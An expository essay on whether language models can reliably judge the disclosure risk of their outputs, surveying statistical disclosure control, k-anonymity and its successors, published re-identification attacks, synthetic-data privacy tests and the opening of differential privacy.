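# Can language models reliably judge the disclosure risk of their own outputs?

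## What disclosure risk is and what it takes to judge it reliably

Disclosure risk is the chance that someone learns a protected fact from a released text or dataset, given what they already know and can do. The idea comes from official statistics. National statistical institutes publish tables and survey files built from confidential answers, so they have long had to decide how much detail they can include without exposing a respondent. The same decision now arises whenever a language model summarises a medical record, draws on a user's stored profile or writes up findings about people.

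One option is to have the model itself judge how revealing its text is. A developer can ask it for an estimate, have it act as an attacker and try to identify who the text is about, or restrict the writing process so that certain details never appear. Whether these methods work depends on what the judge is supposed to estimate, which is less obvious than the definition suggests.

Suppose a research group interviews hospital doctors about their working lives, and a model summarises each conversation for publication. One summary describes "a nephrologist in her late thirties who moved from Ireland to Brisbane" and adds that she has been in treatment for burnout. The summary doesn't name her, but nephrologists (kidney specialists) are scarce, and each further detail shrinks the group until perhaps only two or three women fit. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026)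 has a similar example, in which a woman's age, her work as a nephrologist and the city of Brisbane all remain in a text after redaction has removed the listed private details.

### Two kinds of disclosure

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for European statistical institutes, defines a disclosure as a person or organisation learning something new about another through released data. It distinguishes two kinds. Identity disclosure links a released record or text to a particular person, for example when a reader works out which doctor gave an interview. Attribute disclosure means learning a protected fact about a person, with or without singling out their record.

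The second kind, attribute disclosure, is easy to overlook. Suppose exactly three women fit the description, the group interviewed all three, and all three summaries mention treatment for burnout. Anyone who knows one of these women and knows that she took part has learned about her treatment, even if they can't tell which summary is hers. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, give a legal example in which every case in a collection involving people of one nationality ended in the same verdict, so a reader can infer the verdict for any such person known to be in it. Lison, Pilán and colleagues (2021), in *Anonymisation Models for Text Data*, consider attribute disclosure usually the more harmful of the two. A judge therefore has to check what a reader could learn about a person as well as whether the reader could name them.

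*Measuring Risk*, a guide to statistical disclosure control, lists a third type, inferential disclosure, in which a release lets an intruder estimate something about a person more accurately than before. Agencies generally don't try to prevent this in survey files, because researchers use the files to draw inferences. If the study finds that doctors who emigrate often burn out, readers learn something about every emigrant doctor, including those it didn't interview. Differential privacy formally separates such general inferences from disclosures that depend on one person's data, by guaranteeing that a release would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data were used.

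None of the details in the summary identifies anyone alone, but in combination they might. Researchers call such details quasi-identifiers, and common ones include age, job and town. Pilán and colleagues stress that the possible types are unlimited, and their examples include personal acquaintances, places a person has visited and the number of criminal convictions. Software that looks for names, phone numbers and addresses therefore misses details such as a person's profession, appearance or political opinions. Since nobody can list every type in advance, the judge has to read the text itself, which is much of the appeal of using a language model.

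### Risk belongs to a text and an attacker together

Quasi-identifiers identify someone only when combined with auxiliary information, which is whatever the attacker knows or can look up apart from the release. In this field, "attacker" means anyone who tries to learn the protected fact, such as a curious former colleague. A full description of an attacker covers their knowledge, tools and effort.

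Statistical agencies describe what information an intruder has and how the intruder would use it before they measure disclosure risk. The handbook's chapter on survey files, *Microdata*, calls this description a disclosure scenario. In one standard scenario, a nosy neighbour recognises one or a few people they know well. In another, the intruder matches the released file against an outside archive that contains names, such as a public register. Matching is less likely to succeed when the register is out of date, incomplete or sorted into different categories from the released file.

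The disclosure risk of the sentence about the nephrologist depends on who reads it and what else they can look up. Her colleagues on the ward would recognise her at once. A stranger with a register of doctors could list Brisbane's kidney specialists, but the register might not include their ages or countries of origin. With a search engine and an afternoon, the same stranger may find those details in a conference biography.

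This affects how to interpret any number a judge produces. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) have models estimate how many people match the details in a message that a person wrote. These people form the matching group, and its size is k, a letter taken from k-anonymity, the older rule that at least k records must share each combination of quasi-identifiers. Zheng and colleagues say explicitly that an estimate of k = 1 means that someone who knows the circumstances and knows a person who fits, perhaps a close friend, could be sure who wrote the message. It does not mean that anyone on the internet could find the writer.

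Huang and colleagues measured how much an attack's success depends on what the attacker already knows. They used 1,268 human-written cases from the European Court of Human Rights and an attack that compared each released document with a database of candidate profiles and picked the closest. The attack picked the right person 5.2% of the time when the profiles held only metadata, and 99.4% of the time on the same documents when the profiles were built from the case text. The higher figure applies to an attacker who already has more or less the whole story and only needs to match it to a document, so it is a poor guide to what a stranger could do. But the gap between the two figures shows that a text has no disclosure risk independent of what the attacker knows. A model asked "how identifying is this?" with no attacker specified has to assume one, and two judges may disagree only because they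 assumed different attackers.

### Where a revealed fact comes from

A fact can get into a model's output from three places, and a judge is in a different position with each.

The first is the context, the material in front of the model as it writes. The interview transcript gives the doctor's name, exact age and hospital, and the model has to decide which details to repeat. Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026), in *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, study this case using invented profiles. In their running example, a profile says that a person was born in San Francisco, and the instructions permit mention of the country only. "From San Francisco" breaks the rule, and so does "from California", although it doesn't name the city. They call the second case semantic leakage, which means revealing a protected fact at a finer level than permitted without stating the exact value.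 For the nephrologist, under a country-only rule, "Queensland" would be semantic leakage, and a check that searches the output for "Brisbane" would miss it.

The second place is the training data. Models memorise some of it and can reproduce it later, so a summary might include a detail about the doctor that was never in the transcript. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) identifies birthdays, email addresses and home addresses as particularly likely to leak this way. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), however, argue in *Position* that researchers have overrated the risk of models repeating text word for word from the first, broad phase of training, especially text that appeared there fewer than four times. They are more worried about later training on smaller datasets, which models see repeatedly and which often include what users typed.

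A model can also disclose information by inferring it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) treats the distinction between memorisation and inference as fundamental. In inference, the model derives a sensitive attribute from cues in its input without having stored it. For example, a transcript that never says where the doctor grew up may still mention a school exam and a county hospital, and from these a capable model can write "from Ireland". An attacker can also make the inference after publication. If the summary leaves out Ireland but keeps the exam, a reader's model can still work out the country.

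When the protected fact is in the context, a judge can in principle compare the output with it directly. When the fact comes from training data, the judge has no full record to compare against, since a model can't list everything it has memorised. When the risk is inference, the protected fact may appear in neither the source nor the output, so the judge has to anticipate what somebody else could work out. Researchers have not studied these risks equally. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025, using a model to label them and people to check samples. They found that 48.4% concerned leakage of training data, 5.8% concerned inference of personal attributes, and 2.0% concerned leakage from chats and other context through a model's outputs.

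### Calibration, ranking and the Brier score

Suppose the judge gives each text a probability that a fixed attacker will succeed. The judge is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the texts it rates at 5% turn out to be identifying. Calibration matters partly because some release rules set a risk threshold. Huang and colleagues cite guidance from Ontario's privacy commissioner that uses a threshold of 9% for the risk of re-identification, which means recovering the identity behind a text or record from which names were removed. A judge that assigns 5% to texts whose true frequency is 15% would let through texts that such a rule is meant to stop.

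No one can check calibration on a single text. An estimated 5% chance that the attacker finds the nephrologist is compatible with either outcome. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) makes the same point about patients, whose individual true risks nobody observes; only averages over groups can be checked. Checking is even harder for disclosure, because a hospital finds out whether a patient came back, while a publisher seldom hears that a stranger has worked out who gave an interview. Researchers therefore mostly have to use texts whose subjects they already know and run the attack themselves.

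Ranking is the separate ability to give riskier texts higher numbers than safer ones, whether or not the numbers are accurate. Suppose 10% of outputs are identifying. A judge that assigns 10% to every output is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which texts to hold back. A second judge that assigns 60% to every identifying text and 40% to every safe one is badly calibrated, but it ranks every identifying text above every safe one.

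The usual summary measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the text proved identifying and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The judge that always gives 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, while the judge that separates the groups perfectly scores 0.16. The second judge is still far more useful, because anyone with a few known cases can relabel its 60% as 100% and its 40% as 0%. Relabelling can't make the first judge separate the groups, because it gives every case the same estimate.

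*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) expresses the score as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability penalizes stated probabilities that differ from actual frequencies, so a smaller value is better. Resolution rewards sorting cases into groups whose actual frequencies differ. Uncertainty is the score a judge would get by always stating the overall frequency. The constant judge scores 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09, and the 60/40 judge scores 0.16 − 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.16.

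Siegert also describes a hypothetical forecaster who faces six equally common kinds of case, with true probabilities from 5% to 55%. The forecaster gives the correct probability for five of them but says 100% for the sixth, where the true probability is 55%. The penalty for this overconfidence (0.034) exceeds the credit for sorting the cases correctly (0.029), so the forecaster would have scored better by giving the 30% average every time.

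This score depends heavily on how common the event is. If only 1% of texts are identifying, a judge that assigns every text a 1% risk scores about 0.01. Hoessly therefore warns against comparing scores across datasets with different rates, and against treating a low score as proof of calibration. The score is also lenient about small probabilities. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 on average wherever it falls, so a judge that estimates 1% when the true risk is 11% receives only a small penalty for understating the risk elevenfold. Many important disclosure decisions involve probabilities in that range.

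### What the missed cases add up to

People use the judge's score to decide whether to publish an output or hold it back. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are identifying. The judge flags 80% of those and correctly clears 90% of the 9,000 safe ones. It clears 8,100 safe outputs and 200 identifying ones, so about 2.4% of the outputs it clears are identifying. It also holds back 1,700 outputs, 900 of them needlessly.

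That is a real improvement on publishing everything, and a judge that attached the right frequencies to its two piles (47% for held back, 2.4% for cleared) would have a Brier score of about 0.06, against 0.09 for the constant judge. It still leaves 200 outputs that give someone away. The same detection rates also mean quite different things when the share of identifying outputs changes:

| Identifying outputs among 10,000 | Missed | Share of cleared outputs that are identifying | Share of held-back outputs that are identifying |
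|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 20 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 200 | 2.4% | 47% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 600 | 8.7% | 77% |

That share also rises with the attacker's knowledge, as the court cases showed, so a system can move down the table even if its outputs stay the same. The misses probably aren't random, though the arithmetic treats them as if they were. A judge that fails to recognize why an unusual career move is identifying will miss it every time, and most of the errors will affect people with unusual careers.

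A reliable model judge needs to assess a text, assess its own text, and flag its own likely errors, and evidence of one ability doesn't establish the others. Much of the testing addresses the first, often with posts, biographies or court documents that people wrote. Assessing its own text poses a further problem. If a model judged "moved from Ireland" harmless and kept it, it may well make the same judgment when it checks the result. Flagging likely errors matters because a judge that misses 200 identifying outputs but marks most of them as doubtful is still useful, since a person can review those. Zheng and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence on this ability, having found that estimates that varied widely over repeated runs were also less accurate. However, their texts were Reddit posts and people's conversations with chatbots, and this kind of variation can't reveal a mistake that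 a model makes on every run.

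## Counting who matches, and why the counts have failed

Most of the methods that statistical agencies use to decide what is safe to publish rely on counting. Officials count how many people fit the same details, or how many firms contribute to a total, and withhold anything based on too few. Anyone with the data can repeat the count, but nobody can check a language model's judgment that a text seems private in the same way. Nearly all experience with these methods comes from survey files and tables compiled from people's answers, and nobody designed them for prose. But a model that estimates how many people fit the details in a text is attempting the same count with less data, and attackers have had a long time to learn where such counts fail.

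### Hiding in a group

In the 1990s, the body that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers medical records on about 135,000 employees and family members, and sold a copy to industry, because it believed the data were anonymous. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes linking the records to a Cambridge voter list she bought for twenty dollars. Both files gave ZIP code, birth date and sex. Six people on the voter list had the same birth date as the governor, William Weld. Three were men, and of those, only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could attach his name to a record of diagnoses and prescriptions.

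Her remedy was k-anonymity. The data holder makes details coarser or deletes them until every combination of quasi-identifiers appears in at least k rows. Suppose a file on hospital doctors includes three women, one aged 34 in Ipswich and two aged 37 and 39 in Brisbane. If all three rows read "woman, 30–39, south-east Queensland", somebody looking for the 37-year-old has a one in three chance of picking her row.

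The rule protects only against matching on details that the data holder thought to include when applying it. If the doctors' file also gives the month each woman joined the hospital, a colleague who remembers that month can pick one row out of the three. Sweeney states openly that she assumes the holder has chosen the right details, and concedes that the holder "cannot always know what each recipient of the data knows". She suggests that contracts and laws can help where the rule does not.

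Even a perfect list of quasi-identifiers doesn't prevent attribute disclosure when everyone in a group shares the sensitive value, as the three doctors treated for burnout did. Sweeney's example table has eleven patients in five matching groups, and in two of those groups everyone has the same diagnosis.

In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues show the same problem in an invented hospital table where every row matches at least three others. All four patients in their thirties have cancer, so a neighbour who saw 31-year-old Bob leave in an ambulance can tell that he has it. The paper also estimates how often this would happen by chance. If 60,000 records are split into 12,000 groups of five, and there are three equally common diagnoses unrelated to the other details, the chance that all five people in a group share a diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. That gives about 148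 uniform groups and 740 exposed people. Real illnesses vary with age and place, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Their fix, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to contain at least ℓ well-represented values of the sensitive attribute. With ℓ = 2, a group might contain heart disease and viral infection in equal numbers. This hides a patient's diagnosis unless the attacker can rule one of them out. In their example, the attacker knows that a patient is Japanese and that heart disease is rare in Japan, and concludes that she has the infection. With a larger ℓ, the attacker has to rule out more values.

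Diversity can also mislead when a condition is rare. Suppose 1% of the people in a file carry a virus, but in one group of 20 people, 10 do. The group is as diverse as a yes-or-no attribute allows, but anyone known to be in it has a 50% chance of infection rather than 1%. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, therefore require the distribution of values in each group to lie within a distance t of the distribution in the whole file. In the virus example the distance is 0.49, which any strict limit would reject. Their distance can also treat related values as close together. This matters for a group that contains only gastritis, gastric ulcer and stomach cancer, because a reader can infer that everyone in it has a stomach complaint even though the diagnoses differ, which is the table version of semantic leakage. The smaller t is, however, the less the table can show about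 how illness varies with age or place, which is usually what researchers wanted to know.

### Unique in the sample, unique in the population

k-anonymity counts rows in the released file. In a survey that interviewed one resident in fifty, this can exaggerate the danger. A woman may be the only person in the file with her combination of details (a "sample unique") while dozens of others in the country share it. The agency would like to know which of its sample uniques are also population uniques, but it has interviewed only the sample. The available methods for estimating the number of population uniques tend to be biased or unstable when the sample is small.

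In *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata* (2002), Skinner and Elliot asked an easier question. When an intruder picks someone from the population and finds exactly one matching record in the file, how often does the record belong to that person? If three women in the population share the details in the record and the survey interviewed one of them, the match is correct one time in three.

They estimate this with a procedure called data intrusion simulation:

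1. Take one record out of the file at random.
2. Put a copy back with probability p, the fraction of the population that the survey sampled. This imitates the chance that the intruder's target took part.
3. Check whether the removed record matches exactly one record in the file, and whether that record is its own copy.

Repeating the procedure many times gives the share of unique matches that are correct. There is a shortcut, because only two kinds of record can produce a unique match. A record with unique details produces a correct match if its copy goes back in. A record that belongs to a pair, meaning two records with the same details, produces a false match if it stays out, because its twin is then the only match left. With U unique records and P pairs, the chance that a unique match is correct is therefore about

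pU / (pU + 2(1 − p)P)

The 2 is there because either member of a pair could be the one removed.

In a 5% sample with 1,000 unique records and 300 pairs, the numerator is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and false matches add 2 × 0.95 × 300 = 570 to the denominator, so a unique match is correct about 50/620, or 8%, of the time. If the agency adds each person's occupation and the counts change to 2,000 unique records and 250 pairs, the figure rises to about 17%. An official can use this calculation to see how much an extra column raises the risk before publishing it.

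The formula has passed a more direct check than most disclosure measures have. Skinner and Elliot tested it on 1991 census records for about 450,000 people in one area of Great Britain, where they knew the true answer. They used age, sex, marital status, ethnic group, economic status and country of birth as the identifying details, which allow about 4.3 million combinations. For samples of 2%, 5% and 10%, a unique match was correct 4.3%, 10.5% and 19.9% of the time, and the formula's average estimates were within 0.1 percentage points of those figures.

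Skinner and Elliot show that the formula can also fail badly. Suppose a survey interviews everyone in each household it selects, no household has more than two people, and household members share their identifying details only with each other. Each pair of matching records then comes from a two-person household, and every unique record belongs to someone who lives alone and is unique in the population. A unique match is therefore always correct, but the formula still returns 8% for the same 1,000 unique records and 300 pairs as before.

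The measure also assumes an intruder who doesn't know who took part. If a colleague knows that a woman answered the survey, a unique record with her details is certainly hers, provided the colleague and the survey both have those details right. The 8% is an average over a whole file, so it can include some people whose match would be correct every time. *Record level measures of disclosure risk for survey microdata* adapts the idea to individuals by estimating, for each record, the chance that a match is correct. This requires a statistical model of the population, which the file-level formula doesn't need.

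### When one firm dominates a total

Counting matches makes little sense for business data. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) points out that exact turnover or payroll figures might make every firm's record unique, so agencies look at how close a record is to others. When they publish totals, they need to ask how accurately someone could work out one firm's contribution.

Suppose a regional total for turnover is 155. The largest firm contributed 100, the next 50, and several small firms 5 between them. The second firm can subtract its own 50 from the total, which leaves 105. Turnover can't be negative, so the second firm learns that the largest firm's turnover is at most 105, which is within 5% of the true figure.

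The p% rule guards against this. An agency withholds a total if what remains after subtracting the two largest contributions is less than p% of the largest. With p = 10, the remainder of 5 is below the required 10, so the agency withholds the total. With p = 5, the remainder exactly meets the requirement, so the total passes. The rule is based on what the second-largest firm could work out, because no other single contributor can subtract as much from the total.

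The rule assumes that firms don't know their small rivals' figures, but often they do. If the small firms contribute 15, the total is 165 and passes at p = 10. But if one of them publishes accounts that show a turnover of 10, the second firm can subtract that too and is back to an estimate of 105 for the largest firm. A stricter version, the prior-posterior rule, assumes that competitors already know each other's figures to within q percent. If they know the small firms' figures to within 50%, only 7.5 of the 15 still protects the largest firm, which is less than the 10 needed. The agency still has to choose q, which means guessing how much firms know about each other.

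Withholding the number may not hide it either. If the agency publishes a national total of 900 and figures for the other regions that add up to 745, anyone can subtract to get the 155. Agencies therefore also have to withhold some harmless figures, and do so consistently across every table that shares a total.

### Human checkers, hired intruders and thresholds

Some data are too detailed to publish. Research data centres let approved researchers analyse them on a secure system, and a member of staff checks the tables, charts and regression results before they leave. This is the closest of the agencies' methods to asking a judge to read a text. European guidelines by Brandt and colleagues (2010) give checkers rules of thumb, such as at least ten people behind each cell of a table and no firm supplying more than half of a total. They also describe a more flexible approach that lets a trained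 checker release a smaller cell that is harmless in context or stop a larger one that isn't. For example, a table showing that all 40 nurses on a ward tested positive for an infection meets the ten-person minimum but reveals each nurse's result.

A checker can judge the output under review but may not know what else has been released. Suppose one researcher publishes a mean income of 200,000 for 25 doctors, and another publishes a mean of 195,000 for the same group without one of them. Each mean covers more than ten people. But the totals are 5,000,000 and 4,680,000, so the omitted doctor earns 320,000.

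The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, recommends the motivated intruder test, which checks whether a reasonably competent person could identify someone in the data if they wanted to. This intruder starts with no prior knowledge but can use the internet, libraries and public records, and can ask people questions. They have no specialist hacking skills and don't commit burglary. An organisation can hire people to act as the intruder.

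A real attempt to identify people is better evidence than a checklist, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If testers try 30 randomly chosen records and identify nobody, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. The result also depends on the testers' skills and tools. Huang and colleagues argue that language models are now practical attackers that can extract cues from carefully redacted text and combine them with outside information, so a "reasonably competent" person can do more now than when the test came into use.

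Agencies use numeric thresholds to turn such evidence into a decision. The 0.09 that Huang and colleagues attribute to Ontario's privacy commissioner is roughly one in eleven, so on the simplest reading each person's details must match those of about ten others. The European Medicines Agency recommends the same figure for published clinical reports. The effect of the threshold depends on which measure of risk the agency compares with it. In a file of 1,000 people where 990 belong to matching groups of 99 and the other 10 are unique, the average chance of picking the right record is 2%. That is below the 9% threshold, but the ten unique people have no protection.

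Agencies sometimes also multiply the chance that an attack succeeds by the chance that anyone tries. If an attempt would succeed 30% of the time and officials think there is a 25% chance of an attempt, the product is 7.5% and the file passes. Officials can test the 30% figure, but the 25% is an opinion about what strangers will want to do. For data on the open web, any estimate of that chance below 100% is hard to defend.

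### Attacks on published data

In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings from some 480,000 subscribers, with names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, wrote a program that scores each subscriber's record by how well it fits an attacker's rough knowledge of someone's viewing. It gives more weight to obscure films and reports a match only if the best record scores well above the second-best. In simulations, eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even when two of the eight were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of records.

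They then tried real auxiliary information, comparing the Netflix records with the public IMDb reviews of a few dozen people. Two people's reviews matched a Netflix record very strongly, though they had no way to confirm the matches. The simulated figures describe what an attacker could do after learning someone's ratings, perhaps in conversation, and the IMDb test shows only that such information is sometimes public. The case is still a problem for anyone who wants to count matches, because every film is a potential quasi-identifier. Almost every subscriber can be singled out by some handful of films, and coarsening the file enough to prevent this would have destroyed most of the information the contest needed.

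Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, showed that releases that each protect privacy alone can fail to protect it together. In their example, two hospitals publish anonymised tables independently. An employer knows a patient's age and ZIP code and that she visited both hospitals. In each table she belongs to a group with several diagnoses, but only one diagnosis appears in both groups, so the employer can infer hers. Both hospitals followed their own rules, and neither could have found the problem by checking its own table. Sweeney had already described a version of this in 2002, in which one data holder releases the same records twice, coarsened in different ways, and a reader links the two tables by diagnosis. She advised basing each new release on the previous one, which works only for a data holder that controls both.

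The edX case is the most informative because experts prepared the data with privacy law in mind. Harvard and MIT published 5-anonymous records on 476,532 students from 17 courses they had run on the edX platform. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, found that the universities had applied 5-anonymity separately to 17 sets of quasi-identifiers. One set was the combination of courses a student took. Each of the others covered gender, birth year, country, enrolment and number of forum posts for a single course. Anyone who knew all of these details could single out 33,925 students, or 7.1%. Many students had left their gender, birth year or education blank, so some apparent matches could be wrong. When Cohen treated each blank as a possible match for any value, 9,125 students were still unique.

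The file even failed its creators' own test. They first made the course combinations 5-anonymous and later deleted some rows to satisfy the other requirements. Each deletion shrank the group of students who shared that row's combination, and 245 students ended up with a unique combination of courses.

Cohen then took the position of an employer reading a job applicant's CV. Of the 16,224 students who had earned a certificate, about a third were unique on the details a CV would show. For 333 students, the match was unambiguous and the data also revealed a course they had failed. Using a one-month LinkedIn recruiter subscription ($119.95), Cohen searched by hand for 135 students who could be distinguished by their certificates and at most one other detail, and identified three. Each had enrolled in a course and not completed it, which their profiles didn't mention. An ethics board had forbidden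 contact with the students, so Cohen couldn't confirm the matches, but estimated a 90–95% chance that they were right. After Cohen reported the problem, Harvard and MIT replaced the file with a heavily redacted one.

Cohen's other attack is theoretical, and it answers the objection that the fault lies in choosing too few quasi-identifiers. Suppose an anonymiser makes details coarser only when it has to, and it publishes two doctors as "30–49, Brisbane" to reach k = 2. If their ages fell in the same decade, it would have published "30–39" or "40–49", so one must be in her thirties and the other in her forties. A reader who knows one doctor's age therefore learns the other's decade. Cohen calls this recovery of hidden detail "downcoding". Cohen proves that for some kinds of data, every anonymiser that works this way lets an attacker recover detail about a large share of the records, even if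 it treats every column as a quasi-identifier.

Those proofs use specially constructed kinds of data, though Cohen argues that one of them is fairly natural. Cohen didn't test the attack on real anonymisation software. The attack requires software that never coarsens data more than necessary, and Cohen believed that none of the free packages guarantees this. So the result rules out a general promise of safety, but it doesn't show that most existing files are vulnerable to the attack.

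### Distance as a stand-in for risk

Synthetic data are artificial rows generated by a program that has learned the patterns in a real table. None of the rows belongs to anyone, which seems to avoid the problem of matching, but the program may reproduce rows it learned from. Developers therefore check the distance to closest record, which is how far each synthetic row lies from the nearest real one.

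Tests of whether synthetic records are too close to real ones use real records held out from the program's training data. One version, which *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes as common in practice, finds the value that only 5% of the distances between real records fall below. Among 1,000 synthetic rows, about 50 should be that close to a real record by chance, and 200 would suggest copying. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) instead proposes counting how many synthetic rows are closer to a training record than to a held-out one, and treats a share near 50% as reassuring. It also warns against deleting exact copies, because if a row that should occasionally appear by chance never does, its absence shows that the real person was in the original data.

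Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, compared such tests with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the original data. Learning that someone's record was included can itself be a disclosure, for example if the table lists patients of a burnout clinic. The researchers combined three older programs for generating synthetic data with three public datasets and attacked 100 unusual records in each of the nine combinations. In seven combinations, every synthetic dataset passed the distance test and two related tests, but the attacks still worked well on many of the records.

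The problem went beyond the unusual records. For one program, Yao and colleagues ran the attack on all 1,000 people in a dataset. They measured how often the attack ranked a synthetic dataset made with a person's record above one made without it, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The attack reached at least 60% for 200 people and at least 80% for 54 of them, although every synthetic dataset had passed. Moving the 5% cut-off anywhere between 0 and 10% made no difference.

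The distance calculation can miss a disclosure because it averages over all the columns. In one US census dataset, only one person's native country was "Holland-Netherlands". When a generating program learned from that person's record, 92% of its synthetic datasets contained the value, and without the record none did. The value alone therefore reveals that the record was used, but the synthetic rows containing it were not the closest ones to the real record.

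Yao and colleagues also tried the average distance as a graded score on newer generating programs called diffusion models. Attacks should succeed less as distance grows, so the correlation should be negative. In four comparisons it was 0.47, 0.11, 0.10 and −0.03, so three of the four were positive, although each rested on only ten datasets. The attacks assume a strong opponent, who already has the target's full record and similar data to practise on, so 200 is not the number of people a stranger could expose. But the test passes all of these datasets, so a publisher can't use it to tell which of them are safe against such an opponent.

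Replacing the distance with a language model's opinion doesn't necessarily help. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) showed models samples of 20 rows and asked whether each sample was real or synthetic, meaning generated by another program. They used the answers to compute a "Disclosure Risk Score", which rises as the model gets better at telling the two apart. A program that copied its source data exactly would get a low score, because nobody could tell its tables from real ones. The study was small, since most of the planned requests failed, leaving 451 usable answers. A small Llama model called nearly every table real in one dataset and every table synthetic in the other. The models' stated confidence averaged between 82% and 99% whether they were right or wrong.

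### The case for the defence

Professional anonymisers reasonably answer much of this by saying that attackers usually choose badly protected data. Neither Netflix nor the Massachusetts insurance body had applied k-anonymity. *A Systematic Review of Re-identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam et al., 2011) found 14 published attacks, only two of which targeted data that had been anonymised to an existing standard. Only one of those two used health data, and it identified 2 people out of about 15,000.

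They also question how much the famous cases prove. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The 'Re-identification' of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, pointed out that the voter list covered only part of Cambridge's population. An unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code, so an attacker with no other information about the governor could not have been sure of the match. Cavoukian and Castro (2014) argued that published attacks come from highly skilled specialists and are therefore weak evidence about ordinary threats.

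These are good reasons not to treat a record that is unique in the file as identified, but the evidence for safety is also thin. One attack on properly treated health data can't establish a rate for health data in general, and published attacks are a poor sample of all attacks. Someone who finds a neighbour's record has no reason to write a paper about it. Researchers whose attacks fail may not publish either, which biases the published evidence in the opposite direction.

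The edX file makes the reply harder to defend. Harvard professors with privacy expertise oversaw the work, lawyers for both universities advised on it, and the team documented its finding that re-identification was unlikely. Cohen's main attack needed a LinkedIn subscription and patience. A defender can still point out that it identified only three of 135 people, who were among the easiest to look for. Cohen replies that the main limit was missing information in the original records, and that k-anonymity deserves no credit for it. On the evidence, careful treatment makes most people hard to find, but the experts didn't know which people it had failed to protect.

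### Why good counts give wrong answers

Much of the trouble comes from auxiliary information that the data holder never considered. The edX team had relevant expertise, but it left course certificates out of its quasi-identifiers while edX was working with LinkedIn to let students display them publicly on their profiles. A data holder is even less likely to be able to list what former colleagues and relatives remember about a person.

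Counts can also fail when someone combines data from a single publisher. The edX team knew that classmates could count one another's forum posts, so it protected the count in each course. It didn't protect the combination of counts across courses, which was unique for 120 students. Twenty students had enrolled in all 16 published courses and could have looked up all 120. Researchers at the US Census Bureau later rebuilt individual records by combining a very large number of figures from the published tables of the 2010 Census.

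The remaining failures come from using a correct number to answer the wrong question. The distances between synthetic and real rows were accurate, but they measured overall resemblance, when one country of birth was enough to expose someone. Better counting would not have fixed that, and it would not protect the nephrologist, whose colleagues would recognise her even if a language model correctly reported that 40 people fit her summary.

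## Limiting what a release adds to an attacker's knowledge

Counting matching people requires guessing what the attacker knows. A different approach limits how much the release can add to anyone's knowledge, whatever they knew before. The most ambitious version comes from the statistician Tore Dalenius, who proposed in 1977 that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it.

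### Why no useful release can meet Dalenius's goal

If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that a man smokes can infer that he is more likely to fall ill, and can raise his premium, even if he never took part in the study. The researchers could prevent this only by withholding the finding that the study was meant to produce.

Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that the problem is general. In her example, a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and an attacker has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker learns little about Gross's height from this hint until they look up the average.

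The proof extends this trick to any private fact. Suppose a release will contain the figure 57, which nobody can predict, and the private fact is the number 12. Someone who knows both can give an attacker their sum, 69. The sum reveals little by itself, but once the attacker reads the release, they can subtract 57 and recover the 12. A useful release has to contain something that readers couldn't predict, so there is always a hint that reveals the private fact when combined with the release.

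Dwork's theorem shows that a damaging hint exists, but not that real attackers are likely to have it, and a data holder could fairly call such hints contrived. The hint in the smoking study is realistic, though, because the insurer only has to know that the man smokes.

Dwork therefore proposed a more modest goal, that including a person's data should add almost nothing to what readers learn about him. A data holder can promise this even though it can't promise that readers will learn nothing about him. The smoker's premium rises whether or not he took part, so taking part did him no harm.

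### The definition and what it allows

Differential privacy turns this promise into a formula. Let M be the procedure that produces the release, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. For every set S of possible outputs, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. When δ is zero, as in Dwork's original version, no output can be more than exp(ε) times as likely with one dataset as with the other. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1.

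The extra term δ allows rare exceptions, and it has to be very small. A procedure that picks one person at random from a million and publishes their whole record satisfies the formula with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million, although it exposes somebody every time it runs.

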